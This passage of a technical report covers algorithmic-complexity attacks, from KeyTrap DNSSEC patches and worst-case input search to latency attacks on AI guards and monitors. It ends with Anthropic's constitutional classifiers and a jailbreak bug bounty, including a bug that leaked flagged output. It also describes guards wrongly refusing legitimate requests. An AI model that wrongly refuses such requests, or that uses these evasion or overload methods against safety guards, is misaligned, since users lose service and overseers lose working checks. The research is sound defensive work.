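ISC also says the standards contain so few fixed limits because limits would have restricted how DNS could be used. A limit of two keys per domain, for instance, would have prevented several companies from signing the same domain. The lack of limits let DNS grow for 37 years without a change of protocol, but left each developer to decide how much work to allow.

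### Four attempts at a work cap

A group of 31 people, made up of vendors, operators and standards experts, prepared the repair. They wanted small changes that they could test quickly, and Heftrig and colleagues attacked each version before its release.

The first patches capped the number of failed checks per lookup, at 32 for Akamai and 16 for Unbound. An attacker could still spread the work over many lookups. Thirty-two checks take about 32 milliseconds, so around 31 malicious lookups a second can occupy one core. The researchers stalled Akamai's resolver with 150 a second. The cap still made the attack harder, because the attacker now needed a steady stream of requests instead of one every few minutes.

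BIND's developers went further and made the software stop at the first failure. But a resolver also has to compute hashes to confirm that a domain's keys match the records published by its parent domain, and the patch didn't limit those calculations. By triggering them with ten requests a second, the researchers blocked more than 72% of ordinary lookups.

Akamai next allowed at most four keys with the same tag, which limited the number of hashes a resolver had to compute. The researchers then used DNS answers that contained hundreds of valid signatures. Every check succeeded, so the limit on failed checks never applied, and four requests a second blocked over 90% of ordinary lookups.

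The fourth version also limited the total number of checks for this kind of answer, including successful ones. Earlier limits had counted only failed checks, which are a sign of wasted work but not a direct measure of it. With the new limit, Akamai's resolver lost no ordinary lookups at more than ten attack requests a second. But in a patched Unbound, one malicious request could still displace about eight ordinary ones.

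BIND's developers also moved validation into separate threads, so that an attack that gets past every limit can use only about half of the processor's capacity. Like time limits in pattern matchers, this contains a slow operation without making it faster. According to ISC, the separate threads also reduced the effect of another flaw, CVE-2023-50868, which its engineers found while testing the KeyTrap patches. That flaw lets an attacker make the resolver compute an excessive number of hashes to confirm that a name doesn't exist.

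Operators could also have stopped the attack by turning validation off. ATHENE's *KeyTrap* advises against this, except as a carefully considered measure during an attack, because doing so exposes users to forged answers. An attacker might even overload a resolver to get its operator to turn validation off.

### What the caps refuse

A resolver returns an error when it reaches its cap, so a cap that is too strict makes legitimate domains unreachable. Cloudflare had already been using tighter limits than the standard allows. In *Remediating new DNSSEC resource exhaustion vulnerabilities*, Shrestha and Wen report that the company often receives complaints about the resulting failed lookups, especially for badly configured domains, but they consider the limits necessary.

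The data on popular domains suggest that a cap of four keys per tag affects almost nobody at present. But the limits differ between programs. *Upper limit values for DNS* (Fujiwara and Thessalonikefs, 2026) lists BIND's current defaults as 16 checks and one failure per fetch, and Unbound's as 32 checks per query. An unusual domain can therefore work for one person and fail for another, and the domain's owner cannot query a resolver for its limits. In *Long-term Solutions to KeyTrap Vulnerabilities*, Heftrig and colleagues warn that this unreliability could discourage owners from using DNSSEC at all. They propose a guaranteed minimum budget that every resolver would honour, and a way for resolvers to announce their limits.

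A more direct fix would forbid keys in the same domain from sharing a tag. *Collision Free Keytags for DNSSEC* (Andrews, Huque and Thessalonikefs, 2025) proposed this rule, but the draft expired that September. During the discussion, John Levine objected that resolvers enforcing the rule would reject a "small but nonzero number of innocent collisions".

The standard hasn't changed. In July 2024, Heftrig asked to change "MUST" to "SHOULD" in the rule about trying every key. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the reviewer found the concern valid but postponed the change to a future revision because it didn't reflect what the original working group had agreed. Resolvers that cap their checks therefore still break the rule. Fujiwara and Thessalonikefs wrote in November 2026 that common limits would need further evaluation.

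### Flaws in and around the limits

Researchers and developers have kept finding work that the 2024 caps did not cover. Fujiwara and Thessalonikefs mention ReTrap, a further family of attacks that use DNSSEC validation operations that still had no limit. In March 2026, ISC's *CVE-2026-1519* (2026) disclosed another way to make BIND use excessive processor time during validation. Unbound's developers had limited hash calculations in version 1.19.1, but according to Vulners' *CVE-2026-42923 Degradation of service with unbounded NSEC3 hash calculations*, one code path bypassed the limit.

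A more serious flaw was in the code that handles an exhausted budget. When Unbound reaches its limit on hash calculations, it can suspend validation and copy the response so it can resume later. NLnet Labs' *CVE-2026-33278* explains that the copying code overwrote a pointer, which let the owner of a malicious domain crash the resolver and possibly run code on it. Ordinary domains rarely exhaust the budget, so normal use was unlikely to expose the bug, but an attacker could exhaust it deliberately. The flaw affected every release from 1.19.1, which introduced the budget, to 1.25.0. Thessalonikefs (2026), in *Unbound*, announced the fix on 20 May 2026 and rated the flaw critical.

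## Programs that search for worst-case inputs

KeyTrap went unnoticed for 24 years because ordinary domains never triggered it, and random tests would not have found it either. Three other methods search for worst-case inputs more deliberately. A person can reason from the structure of the algorithm, as Crosby and Wallach did when they computed colliding strings for Perl. A static analysis tool can examine the code without running it. A search program can try many inputs, measure how much work each one causes, and derive new inputs from those that cause the most.

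### An adversary for quicksort

Quicksort sorts a list by choosing one item, the pivot, and putting smaller items on one side of it and larger ones on the other. It then sorts each side in the same way. Sorting n items takes on the order of n log n comparisons if the pivots split the list fairly evenly, but on the order of n² if nearly everything lands on one side every time. Simple versions are slow on lists that are already sorted, so many programmers choose the pivot more carefully, for example by taking the median of three items.

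McIlroy (1999), in *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort*, showed that careful choice doesn't solve the problem. The C language's standard sorting function relies entirely on a comparison function, supplied by the user, to determine which of two items is larger. McIlroy wrote a comparison function that sets the items' values during the sort.

At first, no item has a value. When the sorter compares two items without values, the function gives one of them a value just above those it has already assigned, and from then on reports that item as smaller than any item still without a value. The function uses a simple rule to guess which item is the pivot and gives that item a value early. The pivot is therefore smaller than almost every other item, so the split is very uneven.

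If each split settles two values, the number of comparisons is (n−1) + (n−3) + … + 1, or n²/4 when n is even. McIlroy measured exactly this number for the sorter in Digital Unix. A median-of-three sorter did no better, because finding the median only gave the adversary an earlier chance to assign values. A sorter that examined more items before choosing a pivot needed about a third as many comparisons, but the number still grew as n².

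The method works even when the sorter picks its pivots at random, because the adversary assigns values after the sorter has chosen. In results listed in OpenBSD's *antiqsort.c*, a test program based on McIlroy's, quicksort with random pivots made about 8.4 million comparisons on 4,096 items. Heapsort, whose worst case is n log n, made 48,233. Introsort, which begins as quicksort and switches to heapsort if the splits are too uneven, made 151,580. Like V8's switch to a linear-time regex engine, the switch to heapsort limits how long the slow method runs and still produces a correct answer.

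Random pivots still help against most outsiders, who can send a finished list but can't supply the comparison function. A list that was bad for one set of random choices will probably be harmless for the next. Universal hashing, like random pivots, is weak against attackers who can watch the program and react.

McIlroy's adversary relies only on a few properties shared by every quicksort he had seen, such as choosing a pivot in a small, fixed number of comparisons, so it needs no details of the particular sorter. Against insertion sort, it forced only n−1 comparisons, the fewest possible. Reasoning about an algorithm's structure can give an exact result, but somebody has to repeat it for each kind of algorithm.

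### Analysing patterns without running them

*Static Detection of DoS Vulnerabilities in Programs that use Regular Expressions* (Wüstholz, Olivo and colleagues, 2017) automates this kind of reasoning for ReDoS with a tool called Rexploiter. The tool converts each regular expression into a network of states, each representing a point a match can reach. It then looks for a state from which the same piece of text can lead back to that state by two different routes, which makes a pattern like (aa\*)\* take exponential time in the worst case. A similar test finds patterns that can take quadratic time or worse.

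Rexploiter's analysis describes all the strings that cause the slowdown, so the tool doesn't have to guess inputs. It uses this description to check whether such a string could reach the pattern in the complete program. If the program rejects email addresses longer than 254 characters, for example, a slow pattern for addresses may be harmless. Rexploiter also times suspicious patterns on Java's own engine, since real engines don't always behave like the theoretical model.

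Rexploiter classified 559 of the 2,864 patterns in 150 Java web applications as slow, or about 20%, including 37 exponential ones. It issued only 46 warnings about complete programs. The researchers confirmed 41 of these by hand, a false-alarm rate of 11%, and for each one they built an attack that made the server hang for more than ten minutes. The drop from 559 slow patterns to 41 working attacks supports the complaint by Bhuiyan and colleagues that examining patterns alone exaggerates the danger.

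The tool is accurate because it covers only regular expressions, for which the theory is well developed. Even that theory has gaps, such as the slow backreferences that Liu and colleagues later found in Snort's rules. Static tools for arbitrary code have to approximate what the code might do. Blair and colleagues point out that when such a tool reports a very long worst case, it is often unclear whether the code is slow or the approximation is too pessimistic.

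### How SlowFuzz searches

*SlowFuzz* (Petsios, Keromytis and colleagues, 2017) took the third route, with a search that requires no knowledge of the algorithm. It is a modified version of a fuzzer that normally looks for crashes. SlowFuzz picks an input from its collection, changes it slightly, runs the target program on it and counts roughly how many instructions the program executes. If the changed input causes more work than earlier ones, SlowFuzz adds it to the collection for further changes. It also records which kinds of change have raised the count and tries those more often.

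In one example, a simple quicksort executes 37 lines of code to sort the list 8, 5, 3, 7, 9. Changing the first number to 1 raises the total to 52, so SlowFuzz keeps the new list. After more changes of this kind, SlowFuzz eventually finds a fully sorted list, which is the worst case for this version of quicksort, without any information about pivots.

| Target | What SlowFuzz found |
|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 41.6 times the work of the easiest input |
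| Simple quicksort | 5.1 times |
| Apple's and OpenBSD's quicksort | 3.3 times |
| GNU's and NetBSD's quicksort | 26% and 9% more work |
| PHP 5.6 hash table | 20 collisions among 64 keys |
| PCRE, when SlowFuzz wrote the patterns | 78 exponential patterns and 765 others worse than quadratic |
| PCRE, when SlowFuzz wrote only the text | 8–25% more work |
| bzip2 decompression | About 300 times the usual time |

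The sorting figures are for inputs of only 64 bytes, and a quadratic algorithm would show larger ratios on longer lists. For insertion sort and the simple quicksort, SlowFuzz reached about 84% of the theoretical maximum.

The bzip2 result shows that a search can succeed suddenly. For the first hour, the compressed files SlowFuzz generated, each at most 250 bytes long, took about 0.0006 seconds to unpack. Six minutes later, one took 0.1 seconds. That file had switched on an obsolete feature that bzip2's designers had added to cope with repetitive data, so an old protection against difficult inputs now slowed the program down. Changing two more bytes made bzip2 call one of its routines 4,845 times instead of once, without making the file any longer.

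SlowFuzz did much worse on the hash table. It needed about 40 hours on one processor to find 20 collisions, starting from an input that already had eight. Crosby and Wallach, who had studied Perl's hash functions, needed about an hour on a much slower machine to find tens of thousands of colliding strings. The two tables used different hash functions, so the comparison is loose, but the difference is large enough to show that an attacker gains a lot from understanding the algorithm.

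SlowFuzz found many slow PCRE patterns when it generated the patterns itself, but most outsiders can supply only the text to be matched. When it instead generated text for 25 patterns taken from web application firewalls, the extra work never exceeded 25%. That result doesn't show that the patterns are safe, because the search may have missed slower inputs.

### Searching whole libraries

SlowFuzz requires someone to write a small program for each function it tests, to turn raw bytes into the kind of input the function takes. Blair and colleagues estimated that they would have needed about 400,000 such programs to test all the Java code in their study. HotFuzz creates the inputs automatically by constructing Java objects of the types that each method (Java's name for a function) accepts, then combining and changing them to increase the running time. It spends at most a minute on each attempt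 to slow down a method, and flags the method if a single call takes longer than ten seconds. It then reruns the flagged case in an ordinary copy of Java and keeps the case if the call still takes more than five seconds.

HotFuzz found 26 previously unknown flaws in Java's standard library and 132 in 47 of the 100 most popular add-on libraries. The searches took about 140 hours on a cluster with 64 processors. One flaw was in Java's arithmetic for very large numbers. Adding 1 to a number with an enormous exponent could take more than an hour, because Java first wrote out all the zeros. Java's developers later made the calculation stop with an error if the result would be too large. Blair and colleagues warn that an attacker could now trigger this error in programs that don't handle it.

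The second run removed only nine of the 167 flagged cases in these two collections, so nearly all of the slow calls were real. But HotFuzz tests methods in isolation and doesn't check whether an outsider can reach them, so the slow calls were not necessarily vulnerabilities. Six methods in the standard library became slow when HotFuzz passed them only empty values, and Oracle replied that malicious input could never reach five of them. Vendors also disagreed about the arithmetic flaw. IBM gave it a vulnerability number, Oracle treated it as a matter of additional hardening, and Google said it was not a security vulnerability in Android.

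HotFuzz ran only about 30% of the methods, because many of them need objects that are difficult to construct. The flaws it found also depended on the starting inputs. In the standard library, it found 13 flaws only when it started with small random values and eight only when it started with empty values.

### The STAC programme

Nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software contains, so it is hard to tell how many a tool misses. DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed this by paying for software with known flaws. Its Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity programme (STAC) began in April 2015 and was due to last four years. According to DARPA's *Space Time Analysis for Cybersecurity*, one group of teams wrote programs with hidden vulnerabilities and another built tools to find them. A control team tried the same problems with existing techniques, to provide a baseline.

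HotFuzz found the intended flaw in only five of 36 STAC programs that were vulnerable to complexity attacks. This result gives some indication of how often it misses flaws, which can't be learned from its 158 discoveries in real libraries. The STAC flaws may have been unusually hard to find, though, because the people who wrote them knew that experts would be looking for them.

The teams that relied on static analysis had different problems. University of Utah's *Space/Time Analysis for Cybersecurity (STAC)* (2021), a final report to the sponsors, describes what its team called the "library problem". In Java, a library often calls the application's code, so an analysis that skips the libraries misses much of the application. But the libraries were too large and interconnected for the team's analysis to handle. A cruder method handled them better but revealed less about the code. The team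 used it to map the program's loops for a human analyst to inspect.

The University of Maryland's *Sound Over- & Under-Approximations of Complexity & Information Security (SOUCIS)* (2018) describes a trade-off between static analysis and fuzzing. Static analysis can in principle prove that a flaw is absent, but it is hard to make both precise and fast enough for large programs. Fuzzing can find a bad input but can't show that no others exist. The team combined the two methods by using test runs to suggest a rule about the program's behaviour, then trying to prove that the rule always holds.

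Corina Pasareanu, a computer scientist who also worked on STAC, described a related compromise. Symbolic execution works out how many resources each path through a program uses, but the number of paths soon becomes unmanageable. Her group therefore explored every path for small inputs only, and let the most resource-intensive path guide the search on larger inputs.

Human analysts found some flaws that would be difficult to find by automatic search. *J-Viz* (2016) presents a tool that draws diagrams of compiled Java programs. One STAC program usually took about six minutes to analyse a 70 KB image, and the analyst had to determine whether any image of that size could take more than 18 minutes. Using the diagram, the analyst made one that took over an hour. The program became about 100 times slower when the red, green and blue values added up to exactly 30. About one in 34,000 possible colours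 meets that condition. A search can't tell from a total of 29 or 31 that it is close, but somebody who reads the code can see the condition.

### Language models as searchers

Language models can now do some of this reading. *ShadowProbe* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combines all three routes in one tool. Static analysis first selects functions with suspicious loops, including loops that call library functions whose running time isn't obvious. To remove the first character of a string, for instance, Python copies the rest of the string, so removing all n characters one by one copies about n²/2 characters. A language model then reads each selected function and writes several small programs that generate difficult inputs of any requested size. Finally, ShadowProbe runs the function on larger and larger inputs and measures how fast the running time grows.

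The researchers tested ShadowProbe on 281 functions from Python's email library, 69 of which they had judged to be vulnerable.

| Method | Vulnerable functions found, out of 69 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowProbe | 49 | 27 |
| ShadowProbe with only one input strategy | 37 | 25 |
| ShadowProbe without measurements | 5 | 7 |
| Fuzzer guided by running time | 5 | 0 |

The language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, cost about $0.006 per function, or less than $2 for the whole test. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave broadly similar results. None of the three was among the strongest models available in 2026, so language models can probably achieve better rates than these.

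In five large projects, ShadowProbe found 162 flaws that had survived a manual check. Maintainers had confirmed 84 of them and fixed 41. Three of the confirmed flaws were in vLLM, a program for running language models. Another was an exponential slowdown that had been in Python's standard library since 2013. The code repeatedly computed the same facts about related classes (templates for objects). Memoisation fixed this, as it had in Snort.

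In these figures, Xie and colleagues count any function whose running time grows quadratically or faster, even if outsiders can't send it large inputs, so much of the code that maintainers confirmed as slow may pose little danger. Even so, developers can now check thousands of functions for the price of a few hours of an engineer's time, and attackers can do the same with any public code.

*CloakFEM* (Zheng, 2026) gave language-model agents a more direct role in the search. Its targets were finite element solvers, which engineers use to simulate physical problems such as the stresses in a structure. The agents changed the description of a problem, checked how much work the solver did, and used the result to choose the next change. With at most 40 runs per problem, they increased the solver's work by a median factor of 2.62, compared with 1.14 for an evolutionary search similar in spirit to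 SlowFuzz. In the most extreme case, the solver needed 247,367 iterations instead of 43.

The agents' advantage nearly disappeared when both methods could make only small numerical changes. The median increases were 1.04 and 1.02 times, although the agents still produced large increases more often. This suggests that much of their advantage came from their choice of larger changes. Zheng ran all the tests on the researchers' own machines and did not try to overload a real simulation service.

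### Why feedback matters

ShadowProbe missed most of the vulnerable functions when it couldn't measure running times, and the kind of measurement matters too. Petsios and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback for SlowFuzz on OpenBSD's quicksort. When SlowFuzz counted executed instructions, it found inputs that caused 3.3 times as much work as the easiest input. When it rewarded inputs for reaching new parts of the code, as ordinary fuzzers do, the increase was only 23%. Slow inputs usually repeat the same code many times, which this kind of feedback doesn't reward. Measuring time with the processor's clock also gave an increase of at most 23%, because random variation in the timings hid the small improvements the search needed to build on.

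The search worked poorly when it relied on clock time, which gives defenders an advantage. Developers can count the steps inside their own programs, while an outsider attacking a remote server has only noisy response times. The advantage disappears if the attacker can run a copy of the software, as with Perl, Snort and BIND.

Feedback is most useful when it shows partial progress. *J-Viz* describes another STAC program, which checked a password one character at a time, so an attacker could time its replies to tell how many characters were correct. For a password of eight lower-case letters, an attacker who learns only whether the whole password is right may have to try all 26⁸ (about 209 billion) possibilities, while one who learns from the timing when each letter is correct needs at most 26 × 8 = 208 attempts.

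The amount of work a program does often provides this kind of guidance, because each additional collision or unsorted pair changes that amount slightly. A check that returns only "allow" or "block" doesn't distinguish an input that was almost allowed from one that was far from it. A numerical score, or a delay that depends on how close the decision was, would reveal more.

Giving attackers only a yes-or-no answer doesn't protect a system whose failures are common. If a random input gets through with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average, or 100 for a check that fails on one input in a hundred. Withholding feedback therefore helps most when failures are rare and the system limits the number of attempts.

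## AI guards whose running time depends on the input

A search like SlowFuzz can find slow inputs only if the amount of computation varies from one input to another. How much it varies depends on how the AI guard reaches its verdict. For some guards it hardly varies, while for others one text can take dozens of times as much computation as another of the same length.

### Fixed and variable costs

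Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A classifier guard that passes the tokens through its layers once performs almost the same operations whether the text is harmless, harmful or confusing. Its running time depends on the number of tokens, so a limit on input length also limits the running time.

That limit should count tokens, not characters, because texts of the same length can produce different numbers of tokens. *Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes a 16-letter word that becomes four tokens when spelled correctly but seven with one typo.

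An early-exit network saves computation by stopping after a few layers if it is already confident of the answer. An attacker who keeps the network's confidence low can make it run every layer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) describes one attack that removed 90–100% of the benefit of early exits. But the designers know the maximum amount of computation in advance, since the network can't run more layers than it has.

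A model that writes text has no such natural limit. It runs once for each token it produces, and stops when it produces an end-of-text marker or reaches a maximum set by the operator. This maximum is often high. In one study that Gu and colleagues cite, 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. Reasoning guards also write text, so their running time varies in the same way. If a guard usually writes 100 tokens and may write up to 6,000, an input that makes it reach the maximum takes about 60 times as long as usual.

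A component with a fixed running time can still create extra work for the next one. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on object detectors, which find things such as cars and pedestrians in camera images. The detectors always evaluated the same number of candidate objects, and their running time changed by no more than 1%. But they passed many false objects to a tracker, which follows objects from one image to the next, and in the most extreme test the whole system became 13.5 times slower.

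### From sponge examples to reasoning models

In June 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time and energy as possible. They believed these were the first denial-of-service attacks on the machine-learning part of a system.

Sponge examples work in two ways. Some make a language model process or produce more tokens. Others leave fewer zeros in the computation, which raises energy use on chips that save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. On language models, the attacks often increased both time and energy about 30-fold. The effect on image models was much smaller. A later study that Gu and colleagues cite could not reproduce the original results, and found that energy use rose by at most about 3% on the image classifiers it tested.

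The researchers also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service, where a 50-character text raised the response time from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The increase is 6,000-fold largely because the starting time was so short, but six seconds is a long time to translate 50 characters. Their program needed no access to the model and searched much as SlowFuzz does, using response times as its guide. They assumed no limit on the number of queries.

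*Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) moved the attack to training. An attacker who controls a few of a model's training updates can make it use more energy on every input. Filtering the inputs doesn't help, because they are ordinary. Cinà and colleagues found that repairing the model may be too expensive for most users.

*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), an earlier survey, sorted attacks by the type of network and by whether the attacker could see inside it. By September 2026, the field also included reasoning models, AI agents and the servers they share. Gu and colleagues compare these attacks directly with hash flooding and ReDoS, because in all three a single ordinary-looking input causes disproportionate work.

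The comparison is weaker when it comes to proving how much work an attack can cause. Crosby and Wallach could calculate the most work that n colliding keys would cause. Most of the researchers in the survey only searched for inputs that require a lot of computation, so Gu and colleagues avoid calling their results worst cases. When an attack makes a model write up to its output limit, the reported slowdown depends mostly on where the operator set that limit.

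Some published figures also exaggerate the slowdown. One attack on reasoning models has a reported ratio of 286.7, but this is the length of the output divided by the length of the attacker's prompt. Under the attack, the models wrote six to seven times as many tokens as they did for ordinary queries.

### Which defences researchers have tested

The table gives some of the results that Gu and colleagues collected.

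| Defence | Result | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining an early-exit language model on altered text | Under attack, it stopped after about 6 layers instead of 11.5 | Accuracy fell by 8–18 percentage points |
| Detecting prompts that prolong reasoning | Over 98% of attacks got past the detectors | – |
| Cleaning images before a small model decides whether to consult a larger one | All 12 methods failed against attackers who adapted to them | – |
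| Limiting how many objects a tracker compares | Tracking time under attack fell from 140 to 13 milliseconds | Other stages remained exposed |
| Scheduling requests and stopping long outputs early | Up to 500% more capacity under attack | – |

Gu and colleagues found no defence that gives comprehensive protection, and many of the methods they reviewed had never been tested against an attack meant to cause delay. They favour hard limits over detection because a limit applies to every input, so an attacker gains nothing by making a malicious input look harmless. This argument works well for protecting a server but less well for a guard, which must still classify the text as harmful or harmless after the limit has stopped its analysis.

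A limit also has to apply to the right quantity. Many object detectors produce thousands of overlapping boxes and then compare them to remove duplicates. One popular program limits the number of boxes only after this comparison, so the limit protects the next component but doesn't reduce the comparison work. The first KeyTrap patches had a similar weakness because they limited failed signature checks but not successful ones.

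A limit on output tokens bounds the computation a reasoning guard uses to generate text, because each token takes one run of the model. Reading a long input also takes computation, so input length needs its own limit. Instructing the model to be concise shortened responses by about 48% in one study, but it isn't a substitute for a limit because the model can ignore the instruction.

Limits on separate stages also don't guarantee a limit on the whole system. When researchers applied the tracker's defence to a different tracker, the attacked tracking stage still took 10.94 seconds, including 10.85 seconds in an earlier step that the limit didn't cover.

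### How a few slow requests overload a guard

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that text an agent reads can make a reasoning guard's analysis 13 to 63 times as long. They also found that a hard budget doesn't solve the problem, because a guard that reaches its limit must either fail open or fail closed.

Increases of this size matter even if they are rare. Suppose a guard can do 100 units of work a second, an ordinary check takes one unit, and 70 requests arrive each second, so the guard runs at 70% of capacity. If 1% of the requests take 60 units each, the average work per request rises to 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.59 units, and the 70 requests need 111.3 units a second, which is more than the guard can do. After ten minutes the backlog is 6,780 units, and a new request waits more than a minute.

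A cap of 10 units per check would reduce the average check to 1.09 units and the guard's load to about 76% of capacity. Without a cap, the guard reaches full capacity when only 0.73% of requests are slow.

Long waits can begin well before that point. Consider a single worker that checks requests one at a time, in the order they arrive. If arrivals are random, the average wait is

λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ)),

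where λ is the number of arrivals per second, E[S²] is the average of the squared checking times, and ρ is the fraction of time the worker is busy. With 0.4 arrivals a second and checks of one second each, the average wait is a third of a second. If 1% of the checks take 60 seconds, the worker is still busy only 64% of the time, but the average wait rises to about 20 seconds. Squaring the checking times gives the rare long ones a very large influence. A service with many workers would do better, because other requests could go around the slow one.

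Gu and colleagues report a similar effect in a simulation of a cloud service near full capacity. An attack that roughly doubled demand increased the 99th-percentile response time (the time within which 99% of ordinary requests are answered) by a factor of 2.3 to 12.8, depending on the pattern in which requests arrived.

For a single request on an otherwise idle system, the delay depends on the guard's normal share of the response time. If that share is f and the guard becomes A times slower, the response takes 1 + f × (A − 1) times as long. For example, a guard that normally takes 5% of the response time and becomes 60 times slower makes the response almost four times as long. The formula assumes that the steps run one after another, as they must when an agent waits for approval before each action.

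### Refusals as denial of service

A fast guard can also make a service unavailable by refusing requests it should allow. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that attackers can trigger these refusals to deny legitimate users access to a model.

Limits on computation don't help against wrong refusals, because a wrong refusal takes no more computation than a correct one. For this reason, Gu and colleagues separate latency attacks from a related group of attacks in which researchers made robots freeze or come to a protective halt but didn't show any increase in computation.

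Overall error rates may not reveal the problem either. If an attacker makes a guard refuse every request from 1% of customers, those customers can't use the service at all, but its overall false-positive rate rises by only about one percentage point. An operator would have to compare refusal rates across customers or sources of text to notice. The operator might respond to complaints by raising the threshold for blocking, which would let more harmful text through.

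### A monitor that needs its own limit

One way to deal with runaway reasoning is to have another model watch for it. In *Beyond Content Safety* (March 2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues built a language model monitor that reads a model's reasoning step by step as it is written. The monitor's instructions describe nine kinds of error, including loops and departures from the original task. If it finds one, it stops the model being monitored.

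In one test, an attack kept a small reasoning model busy for more than 428 seconds, and the monitor cut this to less than 4. The attack made the model write about 34 times as many tokens as usual. With the monitor, the model wrote about a ninth of its usual amount. The monitor therefore protected the server by stopping the task long before a normal answer would have been complete, which left the user without one.

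The monitor raised only two false alarms on 193 correct solutions to mathematics problems. But Wang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as the monitor for that test and GPT-4o for their tests against live attacks, so the results don't show that either version both avoids false alarms and works against attacks. They describe the added delay as negligible, but they measured it only during attacks, when stopping early often saves time. Running the monitor alongside the model also hides some of the delay without removing the computation.

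The monitor's own running time depends on the text it reads. Each time the model finishes a step, the monitor receives that step and all the earlier ones. Over 100 steps of equal length, it receives 5,050 steps' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 100). A server can avoid some of this work by storing its computations for text it has already processed, but the design doesn't limit how much work the monitor does.

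Wang and colleagues describe a case in which the monitor made a task take 19% longer, 50.06 seconds instead of 41.92. The monitor used blank lines to tell where a step ended, but a model caught in a loop produced none, so the monitor received the whole loop as a single step. It detected the loop, but quoted the repeated text at such length that it reached its output limit before finishing its report. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the text after a fixed number of tokens, which would make the monitor check long passages sooner and limit the size of each new piece.

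### Fixed-cost first checks

In two-stage guards such as Anthropic's, the first check takes a small, predictable amount of compute, but the share of requests that reach the second stage still depends on the input.

In the Google DeepMind study of probes, about 8% of cases went on to a language model. Suppose an attacker sends 10% of all traffic and gets all of it passed on to the language model. The language model then receives 0.9 × 8% + 10%, or 17.2%, of the traffic, more than twice its usual load. Gu and colleagues describe an attack on a small model that passed uncertain images to a larger one. The attack increased the share passed on from 46.3% to 99.9% without adding any requests.

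The operator therefore has to plan for more second-stage work than ordinary traffic produces, or limit how much of it each source can cause.

### Separate queues

Separate queues can stop one customer's slow requests from delaying everyone else's. In the image system, researchers gave each source a quota, reserved capacity for logged-in users, and served them first. This protected them, but an attacker with many identities could still create a large total load.

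Adding a limit on the total from all untrusted sources cut the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary requests from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the system rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who had not logged in, up from 2.8%. It answered those requests with the small model instead, and overall accuracy on ordinary images fell from 89.7% to 85.5%.

Separate queues work best when the operator can tell who is responsible for a guard's long running time. This is harder with agents, because a trusted user's agent may read a web page that a stranger wrote.

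### Budgets and timeouts

A reasoning guard's budget can be set in tokens or in time. A token budget, like Suricata's step limit, gives the same text the same allowance however busy the system is. Time limits are still useful as a backstop, because a request may spend most of its time waiting in a queue.

Operators can base the budget on ordinary traffic, but harmless requests also vary in how hard they are to check. If the budget is enough for 99% of harmless requests and the guard refuses everything it can't finish checking, it will refuse the other 1%. That is more than twice the 0.4% false-positive rate of Claude Code's auto mode.

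A budget protects other users, though Zhou and colleagues are right that it doesn't produce a verdict on the text that exhausted it. In the capacity example, a cap of 10 units removed the overload and left only the slow requests unresolved. Without a budget, slow requests may keep a guard from checking anything else, as happened when Snort missed real intrusions.

Whether the guard should fail open or fail closed on the unresolved requests depends on the action. Refusing to send money usually does less harm than sending it unchecked, but delaying the reading of a public file may do more harm than allowing it unchecked.

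A guard also has options between these two. It can apply a stricter threshold than usual to the score from its first check, or send the request to a person to decide, but it has no fallback as reliable as V8's linear-time regex engine. The fallback must also use a fixed amount of computation, and people can review only a limited number of requests.

Software that fails open should at least make it obvious when a check did not run. According to Microsoft, an unfiltered request to Azure OpenAI returns the usual success code, so an application that reads only the code will treat the answer as if it had passed the filter.

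## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers under organised attack

A guard can still reach the wrong verdict when its running time is limited. Anthropic has published a detailed record of people trying to get wrong verdicts from one guard, its constitutional classifiers. The company originally designed them to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

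A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak is a single method that reliably gets a guarded model to answer many forbidden questions. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks because a person without scientific training would need many detailed answers to make such a weapon, and couldn't tell which were wrong.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

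Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and allow. Their example for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed.

A language model without safety training then wrote questions for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so the classifiers would learn to recognise the same content in many forms. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples instead of collecting and labelling real conversations.

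The guard consists of two language models that the researchers retrained for the task. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. After each token the guarded model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the software cuts the reply off if the estimate crosses a threshold.

A single high score permanently cuts off a reply, so the researchers trained the classifier on its highest score so far. They phased this in gradually because relying on the highest score from the start could make training unstable.

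### The first bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them all. The researchers told participants how the guard worked. For most of the programme, they also let participants revise a submission once after learning which answers had counted.

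A language model graded each answer against those of an unguarded model. An answer counted as a success if its score for detail was at least half the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports contained successful answers to all ten questions, although nine had successful answers to more than six. When answers had to match the unguarded model's level of detail, no report had successful answers to more than five questions, and no participant had them for more than six across all their reports combined.

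One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to the software around the guard, which kept sending up to 128 tokens of a reply after the output classifier had flagged it, so they didn't count it as a failure of the classifier. The distinction wouldn't have mattered to an attacker who wanted the answers. The flaw in Unbound's code for exhausted budgets was similar.

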